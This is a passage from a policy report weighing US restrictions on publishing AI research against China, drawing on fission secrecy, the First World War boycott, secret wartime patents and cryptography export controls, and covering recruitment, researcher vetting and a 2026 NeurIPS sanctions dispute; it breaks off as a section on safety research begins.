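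The French refused. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his group expected nuclear power long before any bomb. They feared that others would publish first, which would make it harder for them to raise money. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. A news agency made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already made the French discovery.

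On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

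The plan nearly worked, but how much time it would have gained is uncertain. German chemists had discovered fission themselves, and whether it released neutrons was an obvious next question. But few laboratories had the equipment and the interest to answer it, and Weart finds that only Paris and Columbia were seriously trying. An agreement between the two might have delayed the German programme by months, but one group refused, and that was enough to defeat the plan.

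### Fission in 1940: the journals go quiet

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act, but at its meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. He persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis, and then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Fermi lost his temper but gave in when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb.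 Turner agreed to delay publication.

Even with this system in place, the *Physical Review* printed a letter on 15 June from two Berkeley physicists who had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium, without seeing its connection with bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a new subcommittee of the National Research Council, was by then writing to journal editors with a voluntary plan. Editors would send him papers on fission, and his committee would circulate them by post for comment and release the harmless ones. The rest would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything that Americans published on fission, without any government order.

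Weart's strongest evidence that withholding research mattered is Fermi's unpublished measurement of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi's measurement showed that carbon would work. German physicists measured carbon later, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied instead on heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart writes that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

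Later research weakens that claim. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. They found that Walther Bothe, who made the German measurement, misjudged pure carbon, partly because a colleague had found no boron (a very strong neutron absorber) in graphite. But Bothe was right that his graphite was unusable. Impurities in the best German graphite absorbed about five times as many neutrons as those in the purest American grade. The Americans could make graphite from a very clean Pennsylvania petroleum coke, while Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940. According to EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, Fermi's tests in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's, and the Americans found the Pennsylvania coke later that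 year.

Fermi's figure would still have been useful to the Germans. Werner Heisenberg had predicted in 1939 that pure carbon absorbs very little, and an American measurement would have given his colleagues a reason to trust him over Bothe and to look for the impurity sooner. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron several months after Bothe's experiment. Secrecy probably delayed the German programme's understanding by some months, but even with the answer, the Germans would still have lacked the coke they needed. A Chinese laboratory that reads an American training recipe but lacks the chips to use it is in a similar position.

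Withholding Turner's paper achieved less than it might seem. In July 1940, within two months of the paper, the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the army that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new explosive element. He was thinking of neptunium rather than plutonium, but the idea was essentially the same.

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist then serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union build one too, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

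Flyorov's letter followed other warnings. In February 1941 the physicist Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, called for military work on atomic energy, drawing on research papers published mostly abroad. Soviet spies were also reporting on the British programme from 1941. But Flyorov's reasoning was sound, because papers on a busy subject had stopped appearing all at once. A government that suddenly stopped AI papers on one method would give Chinese researchers a similar clue. The risk is smaller for techniques inside flagship models, because American companies publish so little about these that more silence would hardly stand out.

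### Cut off from the frontier, 1914 to 1926

The fission case shows what a few laboratories failed to learn because others withheld their results, but not how losing access to research affects scientists in general. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured this effect in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* using the First World War, which split the scientific world into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists excluded Central scientists from international associations and most conferences until 1926.

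Stamps in the Harvard library show that a leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication before the war, about 500 days after in 1917, and still around 100 days after in the early 1920s. In papers from 160 leading journals, the economists found that the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to citations of work from home. Scientists cited the enemy's pre-war papers as much as before, so the main cause was probably that they didn't know about the new work, rather than that they refused to credit it.

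The economists measured the damage by comparing fields that had depended on the enemy's best research with fields that had not. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to frontier research were to work from the enemy camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The study followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930, allowing for each person's usual output and for changes that affected everyone in a given year. Its estimates imply that after 1914 biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year relative to biologists. For Italian physicists, who depended on the enemy camp more than almost anyone, the implied drop in output was 55% relative to a field that relied only on research from home.

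Fields that depended on the enemy's most cited 1% of papers suffered at least twice as much damage as fields that depended on the top 3%. In fields like American biochemistry, the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell by an amount equal to its prewar level.

War disrupts science in other ways, and the economists tested for several of them. The results held when they allowed for war deaths in each country and when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons. Scientists who depended on foreign research did not die in greater numbers than other scientists. Statistical controls cannot remove every effect of a world war, but the comparison between fields in the same country is convincing, especially for the United States, where no fighting took place.

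The boycott of Central scientists is the best historical evidence for the premise behind restriction, that losing access to a rival's best papers makes researchers less productive. It also shows the harm done when both sides withhold their work. According to an LSE blog post, the boycott hurt the whole international scientific community, not only the Central scientists it targeted. A Western country that restricted publication alone would avoid that loss only as long as China kept publishing.

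The one-third drop in output is closer to an upper limit than a forecast for AI. The war and boycott cut off entire literatures, along with letters, visits and conferences, for about twelve years. An AI restriction would cover only some methods from some laboratories, and Chinese researchers would still have the rest of the Western literature, the AI products and one another's papers.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

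From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an application secret. The inventor received no patent while the order lasted and, after Congress raised penalties in 1941, risked up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied the programme, which covered more than 11,000 applications, about one in 25 filed during the war. At the peak, officials made more than half of the applications secret in the fields they watched most closely, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

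Staff from four agencies reviewed the applications. One of them said he asked whether an invention bore directly on the war and whether the enemy could use the information. A single agency's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it. Officials could lift an order if the enemy already had comparable technology, essentially the foreign availability test used in export control, but they seldom did so before the end of the war. Of 4,837 orders in the files of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime research agency, only 311 have a note that officials had lifted them. An official of the time described a natural tendency to play safe. An AI rule with a similar exception could easily keep American papers under restriction long after a Chinese laboratory had published the same method.

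Secret patents were better than average, so Gross could not simply compare them with the rest. The government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders at once, in November 1945, so an application from 1940 had typically spent years under secrecy, while one from 1945 had spent only months. Gross compared the secret patents of each year with other patents from the same year and technology, then tested whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy had lasted.

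For firms without contracts from the research agency, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Most of this gap came from follow-on inventions made three to four years after the original, and it later faded. Secrecy thus appears to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, though later inventors returned to the ideas. Gross found no such effect for the agency's contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. This suggests that much of the damage comes from isolation and that controlled sharing among trusted firms can reduce it.

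The programme also changed what firms worked on. The estimates imply that if all of a firm's wartime patent applications in a technology were put under secrecy, the firm was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that technology from 1946 to 1950 than if hardly any were. The effect was strongest for small firms and those without a government customer, and it lasted until at least 1960. Gross thinks research itself probably fell, though some of these firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Large firms find it easier to rely on trade secrets, so if that were the main explanation, their patenting should have changed more than small firms' did, but it changed less.

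Secrecy kept inventions out of print. Gross collected 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during World War II, nearly 100 of them in secret patents, and traced their use in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. The words from secret patents appeared no more often than the other new words until 1945, when their use jumped. It stayed higher for at least a decade.

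This is strong evidence that the public did not learn about the inventions, but weaker evidence that the enemy did not. Words in American books cannot show what German engineers knew, and Germany had its own radar programme. The government was also keeping its own research secret, which would have kept some of the same words out of print. Even so, the programme achieved its immediate aim on a large scale. Conditions were favourable because the enemy countries could not trade freely with American firms or send them students, and the firms could hardly sell a secret invention to anyone but the government.

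### Cryptography, 1970s to 2000

In 1951 Congress allowed the government to issue secrecy orders in peacetime, and in the 1970s the government used them against academics who studied codes. Until the 1970s, intelligence agencies had done most of the work in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption. Anyone can use a person's public key to lock a message, but only that person's private key opens it, so strangers can communicate securely without first exchanging a secret. The next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a practical way of doing this.

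In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, wrote to the engineers' association that published much of this encryption research. He warned that sending such papers abroad without a licence might break arms-export rules. On a lawyer's advice, Hellman presented his students' results himself at a conference that autumn, because Stanford could defend a professor more easily than a student. In 1978 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on two civilian encryption inventions, one by a university professor, and withdrew both within the year after public protests.

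The NSA and the universities then tried a voluntary arrangement similar to Breit's. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers send cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, and the author could refuse. Some researchers took part, but the field still grew in public, with annual international conferences from the early 1980s. Foreign researchers had no reason to join. In 1987 the US government issued a secrecy order on an invention by three researchers in Israel, but they had already presented it at conferences, and the government soon had to withdraw the order.

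A secret kept by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, gives a rare measurement of how long such knowledge stays hidden. Clifford Cocks worked out essentially the RSA encryption method there in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret, but American researchers found it independently about three and a half years later. GCHQ revealed only in 1997 that Cocks had found it first.

In 1974, while designing the cipher that became the American standard, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers by comparing the encrypted versions of pairs of slightly different messages. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. It stayed out of the open literature for about sixteen years, until two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in 1990. Other intelligence services may have found it earlier without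 saying so. Few people outside the agencies were working on ciphers when the secrecy began, and IBM could use the knowledge to protect a product without revealing it.

The export rules applied to products as well as papers. In the early 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations and two larger computers to break a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. American customers could get a version with 128-bit keys, which would have taken 2^88 times as long to search.

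The knowledge needed for strong encryption was already available abroad. Researchers in Switzerland had published a strong cipher called IDEA, and Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP, which used it, spread across borders soon after its first release in 1991. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A bank in Frankfurt that could not buy strong encryption from an American company could buy it elsewhere.

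The controls did have some effect. Most people abroad used whatever encryption came with their American browser or operating system, so for years much of the world's ordinary traffic was less protected than it could have been. Intelligence agencies presumably benefited. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended relaxing the controls gradually but not abolishing them.

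The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages, under pressure from companies that were losing sales and while courts considered whether encryption code counts as speech. It moved commercial encryption off the list of munitions in 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies export most retail products with keys of any length after a single review. Later that year it chose a cipher by two Belgians as its new encryption standard. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites to use the weak encryption once made for export, which endangered users in America too.

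### How AI compares

The table compares five specific secrets with OpenAI's method for training reasoning models. It leaves out the First World War because the war cut scientists off from whole literatures, and it leaves out secret patents because nobody has measured how fast rivals made the same inventions.

| Secret | Groups close to the result | Time until another group had it | Product on sale? | Did a rival publish? |
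|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission, 1939 | Two | Days | No | Yes |
| The idea behind plutonium, 1940 | A few, in several countries | About two months | No | No |
| RSA encryption, 1973 | Very few | About 3½ years | No | Yes, in 1977 |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | Very few | About 16 years | Yes, but it did not reveal the method | Yes, in 1990 |
| Strong encryption software, 1990s | Hundreds of companies | Already abroad | Yes | Yes |
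| Reasoning models, 2024 | Several companies | 130 days | Yes | Yes |

The number of capable groups explains much of the variation. But although only two groups were close to the neutron result in 1939, they reached it within days of each other, because the discovery of fission had raised the same obvious question for both. The cryptographic secrets lasted for years because hardly anybody outside the agencies was working on the same question. AI in 2026 has far more researchers than either field had, and they work on widely shared problems such as reducing the computation needed to process long texts. Most efficiency techniques would therefore probably be rediscovered quickly, like the neutron result, rather than stay secret for years, like differential cryptanalysis. The exceptions would be techniques that only very large experiments reveal.

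Commercial use makes secrecy harder to maintain. The physicists of 1940 had nothing to sell, so they gave up recognition but no income by staying silent. Encryption companies lost foreign customers every year the export rules lasted, and they lobbied until the rules changed. AI companies earn far more from abroad than encryption companies did, and would resist a ban on selling models abroad much more strongly than a ban on papers, because they can keep a method secret and still sell the product.

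Whether holding back research worked also depended on what rivals were publishing. The American physicists' silence in 1940 worked partly because Britain, France and Germany had already stopped publishing, which left the United States as one of the last open sources. In 1939, and again with encryption, a single country could not control what others released. AI is closer to these two cases as long as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot keep publishing. If Beijing stopped them, the situation would begin to resemble 1940, and an American paper would more often be a rival's only public source for a technique.

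The encryption controls suggest that a restriction can slow ordinary users even when it doesn't stop experts. Capable foreign engineers had strong encryption throughout, while people who relied on default settings did not. A rule against releasing AI weights might likewise affect opportunistic misusers more than Chinese laboratories. But weak encryption most hurt ordinary people with something to protect, and a rule against releasing weights could similarly hurt defenders who rely on open models.

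Breit also needed only a few letters to close the main channel of publication, because in 1940 nearly every important American physics paper passed through the office of one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. No AI official would have that advantage. AI researchers post papers online themselves, often before any editor has seen them, and companies publish technical reports on their own websites. A voluntary agreement would therefore need the consent of the laboratories.

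## What would restriction cost open science and recruitment?

A laboratory that stops publishing loses the help of outside readers, who can check a method, combine it with others and find uses that its inventors missed. Gross found that wartime secrecy held back such follow-on inventions when the firm behind a secret patent had no contract with the wartime research agency. Restricting AI papers could do the same to American research, and American employers would no longer be able to offer recruits the same freedom to publish.

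### How public methods build on one another

When a transformer compares the tokens in a text, it fills a large table of scores. Moving that table between a chip's big, slow memory and its small, fast memory can take longer than the arithmetic. In 2022 researchers at Stanford University published FlashAttention, which works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory. It gives the same answer as the standard method without storing the whole table.

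The following year, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reduced a different kind of waste. Programs that serve models to users reserved one long stretch of memory for each conversation's key-value cache in case the text grew long, and much of it stayed empty. The Berkeley method, PagedAttention, allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, this lets a server handle two to four times as much work at similar speed. Engineers can use both methods in the same system, and companies with far more chips than either university have adopted them. Neither group could have started this work if Google had kept the transformer secret in 2017.

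The transformer depended on an earlier paper from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues there described residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input, which makes it possible to train much deeper networks. Google's researchers built residual connections into the transformer two years later. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article by Damien Ma of Carnegie China, reports that *Nature* counted the residual-network paper as the most cited research of this century. Kaiming He now has tenure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind.

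Universities and small firms depend most on published efficiency techniques because they cannot make up for a missing one by buying more chips. In 2024, researchers at Brown University measured how long academic hardware would take to train a language model with a billion parameters. The model's developers had used 64 chips for three days. At that rate, four chips would have needed 48 days. The Brown group found that four chips could train the model in 18 days with well-chosen settings and public efficiency methods.

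A widening gap between private and public knowledge also makes it harder for open projects to compete. Interviewed for *AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, pointed out that developers had built Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, when companies knew little that was not public. He expected fewer such projects as the gap grew.

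### What companies still disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 indicators covering how they built their flagship models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

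The fall in scores may overstate how much more secretive companies became in a year. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. It also added companies such as xAI, which scored 14, and the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Firms that prepare their own reports usually score higher. The clearest signs of decline are therefore facts that a company once disclosed and no longer does. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. A year later it published none of them, although its overall score was among the highest.

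The index is also a poor measure of how many efficiency techniques companies publish. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta average 30 points, although all three have released open weights and DeepSeek describes its attention methods in detail. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and still sell models. However, IBM is not competing to build the most capable model.

Academics need information about training data and training compute, which are among the subjects companies disclose least. To measure how fast algorithms improve, researchers must know how much compute each model used, or estimate it if the developer won't disclose it. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization. A rule meant to keep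 training recipes from China could make this worse by giving companies a respectable reason to withhold facts that would help no rival.

However, open publication has not collapsed. NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, accepted 5,823 papers in 2025. Google was its top institution in 2022, but by 2025 Peking University ranked first, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). The growth of Chinese universities could have produced that change even if Google had published as freely as before.

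### Who loses while China stays open?

Under a unilateral restriction, American laboratories would hide their methods from one another and lose the improvements that outside readers would have made. They could still read Chinese papers. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China (2026) that innovations from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had already changed industry practices.

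A simple example illustrates the rough size of the first loss. Suppose four American laboratories each find three techniques a year, each with a compute multiplier of 1.2, and an unpublished technique takes four months on average to reach any other laboratory. Each American laboratory then gets the other three's nine techniques four months late, so at any time it lacks about three. A Chinese laboratory gets all twelve American techniques late, so it lacks about four. Chinese techniques don't affect the comparison, since everyone can read them immediately.

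| Arrangement | Techniques an American laboratory lacks | Techniques a Chinese laboratory lacks | American advantage from methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month wait for everyone | 3 | 4 | 1.2× |
| Restriction doubles the wait for everyone | 6 | 8 | 1.4× |
| Restriction, with full sharing among the four | 0 | 8 | 4.3× |
| The same, but with four times as many leaks | 0 | 4 | 2.1× |

If a restriction doubled the wait for everyone, it would raise the American advantage by only 20%. Each American laboratory would also lack three more techniques than before, which is like losing 42% of its chips. These numbers are invented, but in general, when several laboratories in one country hide their work from everyone, each loses nearly as much as the foreign rival.

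The example probably overstates the harm to the largest companies. Engineers often move between them, so techniques may spread faster within Silicon Valley than to Beijing. These companies also already keep most of their best techniques secret, so a new rule might hardly change what they learn from each other. In that case, universities and small firms would suffer most of the harm, since they rely on public papers and rarely hire people away from OpenAI.

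### Could laboratories share in private?

Supporters of restriction can reply that laboratories could keep research secret from China while still sharing it at home. This is attractive because sharing among the four laboratories triples the advantage of restriction alone, as the third row of the table shows. Some historical evidence also supports the reply, since Gross found no loss of follow-on inventions among contractors, who could share secret work.

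Sharing weakens security because more people know each secret. In the earlier example of how techniques leak, a technique got out of one laboratory through staff moves and leaks at a rate of 0.5 a year, and was rediscovered elsewhere at a rate of 1.0. If four laboratories knew the technique and each leaked at the same rate, the total would rise from 1.5 to 3.0 a year and the wait would fall from eight months to four. The last row of the table shows the result. Sharing would still be better than isolation, despite the shorter delay.

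It would also require companies to share their most valuable secrets with their closest competitors. A laboratory that finds half of all the techniques would give away far more than it received from any single partner, so the strongest laboratory has the most reason to refuse.

A government could clear selected academics to read restricted work and comment on it. That would preserve some outside checking, but a cleared student could not publish a thesis that relied on the material, and other scientists could not repeat the experiments. Officials would also have to guess which people might be useful. Doctoral students led the work on FlashAttention, and officials granting clearances in 2021 might well have overlooked them.

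### What is the freedom to publish worth to researchers?

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tried to measure how much salary researchers give up for scientific freedom. Comparing salaries across researchers is misleading because the ablest tend to get offers that are both better paid and freer. Stern therefore surveyed postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers and compared the offers each person received. Jobs that allowed publishing paid roughly a quarter less. The pattern held when he excluded academic posts, but it depended critically on making the comparison within each person. The sample was small, and pay and career paths in biology were very different from those in AI today.

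*The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, suggests that an average hides wide differences. Some scientists would give up publishing for no extra pay, while others would want much higher pay. Those who valued publishing mainly as a way to get their next job asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. Abler and better-trained scientists asked for more. If AI researchers are similar, a restriction would force an employer to raise pay most for the people it most wants to hire.

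Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that openness helps him recruit. He told the Chinese business publication Waves in July 2024 that the company loses little by publishing papers and open-sourcing models, that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that this generosity gives a company cultural appeal. DeepSeek has since recruited well. The Hoover Institution counts 356 authors across the company's seven main papers, up from 223 across the first five, and finds the group more cited and better credentialed than a year earlier. But R1 made DeepSeek famous, and fame would attract applicants to any company. DeepSeek's authors are also more cited partly because so many people cite R1.

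In April 2025, the Financial Times revealed Google DeepMind's six-month publication embargo and reported that stricter vetting of papers had contributed to some staff leaving. One former researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish kills a research career.

DeepMind's employees also complained about their contracts. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that noncompete clauses made some of them wait six months or a year before joining a competitor, with senior researchers on full pay. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now works for Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week "in despair" over these terms. He had an interest in saying so, because some were asking him for jobs. Google replied that its contracts met market standards and that it used the clauses selectively.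 Noncompete clauses are unenforceable in California, and some British staff considered moving there.

A non-compete clause slows the leak of secrets through departing staff, which a publication rule does not prevent. But the two together leave a researcher without recent papers to show and unable to start the next job, so an employer that imposes both should expect to pay researchers extra.

The leading closed laboratories can evidently still recruit researchers while restricting publication. 凤凰网 cites an analysis by The Economist which found that 15% of the contributors to GPT-5 held at least one Chinese degree, and a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. When he interviewed Sheehan and Pouget in 2023, Jordan Schneider predicted that the culture of openness would lose. He argued that a researcher might prefer to publish but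 would find it hard to turn down a rival offering four times the salary. Frontier companies also offer huge numbers of chips and the chance to work on the strongest models, which many researchers may value more than another conference paper.

These hires don't show how many researchers turned OpenAI down because they wanted to publish, and nobody has counted them. Pouget also explained that companies originally published to build a reputation that would attract talent, when the results were worth little money. Now that the results are worth billions, it can make sense for a company to pay people to stay silent.

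A government rule would have a wider effect than one company's policy. An American researcher who dislikes secrecy at OpenAI can take a lower salary at a university and publish. If the rule covered universities too, universities would lose one of their few advantages over companies, and a researcher determined to publish efficiency techniques would have to go abroad.

### Where leading AI researchers train and work

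Much of the debate still relies on figures from 2022, when far more leading researchers worked in the United States than in China. The Carnegie Endowment updated them in September 2026, using data on more than 10,000 of the 25,677 NeurIPS 2025 authors. It counts people as coming from the country where they earned their first degree, which is not always their country of nationality.

| Authors of NeurIPS papers | 2022 | 2025 |
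|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each American-origin one in China | 46 | 30 |

The 2022 edition used a much smaller sample, so small differences between the columns may be due to chance, but the 12-point fall in the American share is too large to dismiss. Only 13% of the 2025 authors earned their first degree in the United States.

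The United States still attracts far more researchers than it loses. In the sample, it has 2,145 more researchers than it educated as undergraduates, while China has 1,729 fewer. These totals reflect moves over whole careers, not in 2025 alone. The share of US-based researchers with a Chinese undergraduate degree has risen by four percentage points since 2022, so American AI now depends more on Chinese graduates, even though a smaller share of them leave China.

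China has had little success attracting foreigners, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The Carnegie percentages imply that about 95% of the leading researchers working in China earned their first degree there.

Most established Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

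The Hoover Institution finds almost the reverse among DeepSeek's authors, with most of those who trained in the United States having gone home. The two results are compatible because Sheehan and Zhuang began with people who already had positions in America, while the Hoover researchers began with people who had written papers for a Chinese company. Neither sample includes students who recently chose a Chinese university over an American one, such as Tsinghua over Stanford, and the change seems to be greatest among them. More than half of DeepSeek's authors have never had an affiliation outside China. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Stanford's latest AI Index also found a sharp slowdown in AI experts moving to the United States.

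Carnegie's researchers attribute the change to better jobs in China and tighter American visa rules, and do not mention publication. Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago, researchers who wanted to do the best AI work had to come to the United States, but that China now offers many such opportunities. ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou were among the Chinese companies recruiting at NeurIPS in 2025. A publication restriction would therefore probably affect recruitment less than visa rules do. It would still make recruitment harder, at a time when Chinese graduates have good alternatives at home, some at companies that publish.

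### A conference rule that lasted four days

Chinese institutions can react strongly to exclusion, as they did with NeurIPS in March 2026. The conference's handbook, published on 23 March, tied submissions to American sanctions law and linked to a database much broader than the list earlier conferences had used. The companies affected included Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, according to Caixin Global (2026). On 25 March the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers or review for the conference.

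On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for technology professionals, said it would stop funding members' trips to NeurIPS. Baptista reported for Reuters that the organisers reversed the rule the same day and apologised, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers. They went back to barring only people and organisations on a narrower sanctions list, which the US Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers.

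The reversal did not end the dispute. The Wire China reported in April that CAST would still not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing scientists, and that it had asked organisers of Chinese conferences how to make them more competitive. One Chinese scientist said many of his colleagues had decided not to submit, for fear of harming their careers. Some researchers outside China also objected. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reported that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review any papers for that year's NeurIPS.

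Unlike a publication restriction, the NeurIPS rule would have kept Chinese work out of an international conference without hiding any American work from China. In 2023, Sheehan had made the same point about joint research. Anyone with enough skill, data and computing power can rebuild a method from a paper online, whether or not they know its authors.

A publication restriction would hide American work but might prompt a similar response from China. If Chinese institutions began to reward publishing at home and in Chinese, even without an order from Beijing, American researchers would find their work harder to follow. Contact between the two research communities was already declining. AI collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019, according to an analysis of 1.4 million scientific publications by Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney. A professor at a leading American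 public university told The Wire China that he now sees hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

### Vetting researchers without excluding them

Some proposals would protect secrets by checking who handles them, and leave most hiring and publishing alone. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, calls for "smart openness", which would keep education and basic research open by default and apply safeguards only in clearly defined sensitive fields. He warns that excluding people by nationality would reduce American research capacity and speed up China's efforts to do without the United States.

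Excluding researchers can also send their ideas to the countries it is meant to keep them from. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a researcher denied a federal grant because of past affiliations still has the idea, and now has a reason to look for money abroad.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) sets out a detailed scheme. It borrows the technology control plan, a set of written rules that defence contractors and chipmakers have long used to decide which employees may see controlled technology. The depth of the check depends on the damage a person could do:

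| What the employee can reach | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary systems, as for most staff | Immigration status and sanctions lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of dangerous biological and cyber abilities | Travel, business ties and continuing contacts with certain countries |
| Raw model weights, or the power to switch off safeguards | A review modelled on government security clearance, repeated continuously |

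The company would also record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a powerful model can produce sensitive information that isn't in any stored file.

The scheme creates practical problems for employers. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export to that person's country and may need a licence. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. There are exceptions for citizens of some partner countries but not for Chinese citizens. Under the stricter rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse all licences for Chinese citizens. California, where most frontier laboratories have their headquarters, also gives job candidates the right to a copy of certain background reports, which can make a confidential check for foreign influence impractical. The government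 could solve this by keeping the sensitive information and giving the company only a recommendation.

Because there was no graded system, the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models forced the company to bar its own foreign employees from both models until the government lifted the controls. Georgetown's CSET estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, so even a short exclusion can stop a lot of work.

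Vetting is practical only while few jobs involve controlled material. If one researcher in 20 needed access that requires a licence, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, 100 of them Chinese citizens, would have to apply for licences for about five Chinese employees. If the government also controlled efficiency techniques, nearly everyone who trains models would need to see controlled material, and the laboratory might have to apply for almost all 100.

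## What would restriction do to safety research?

Safety researchers study how AI models deceive people, give dangerous help or evade control, and how developers could prevent this. Researchers outside the big companies depend on downloadable weights and detailed papers, and a publication restriction would limit both.

### What outside researchers need

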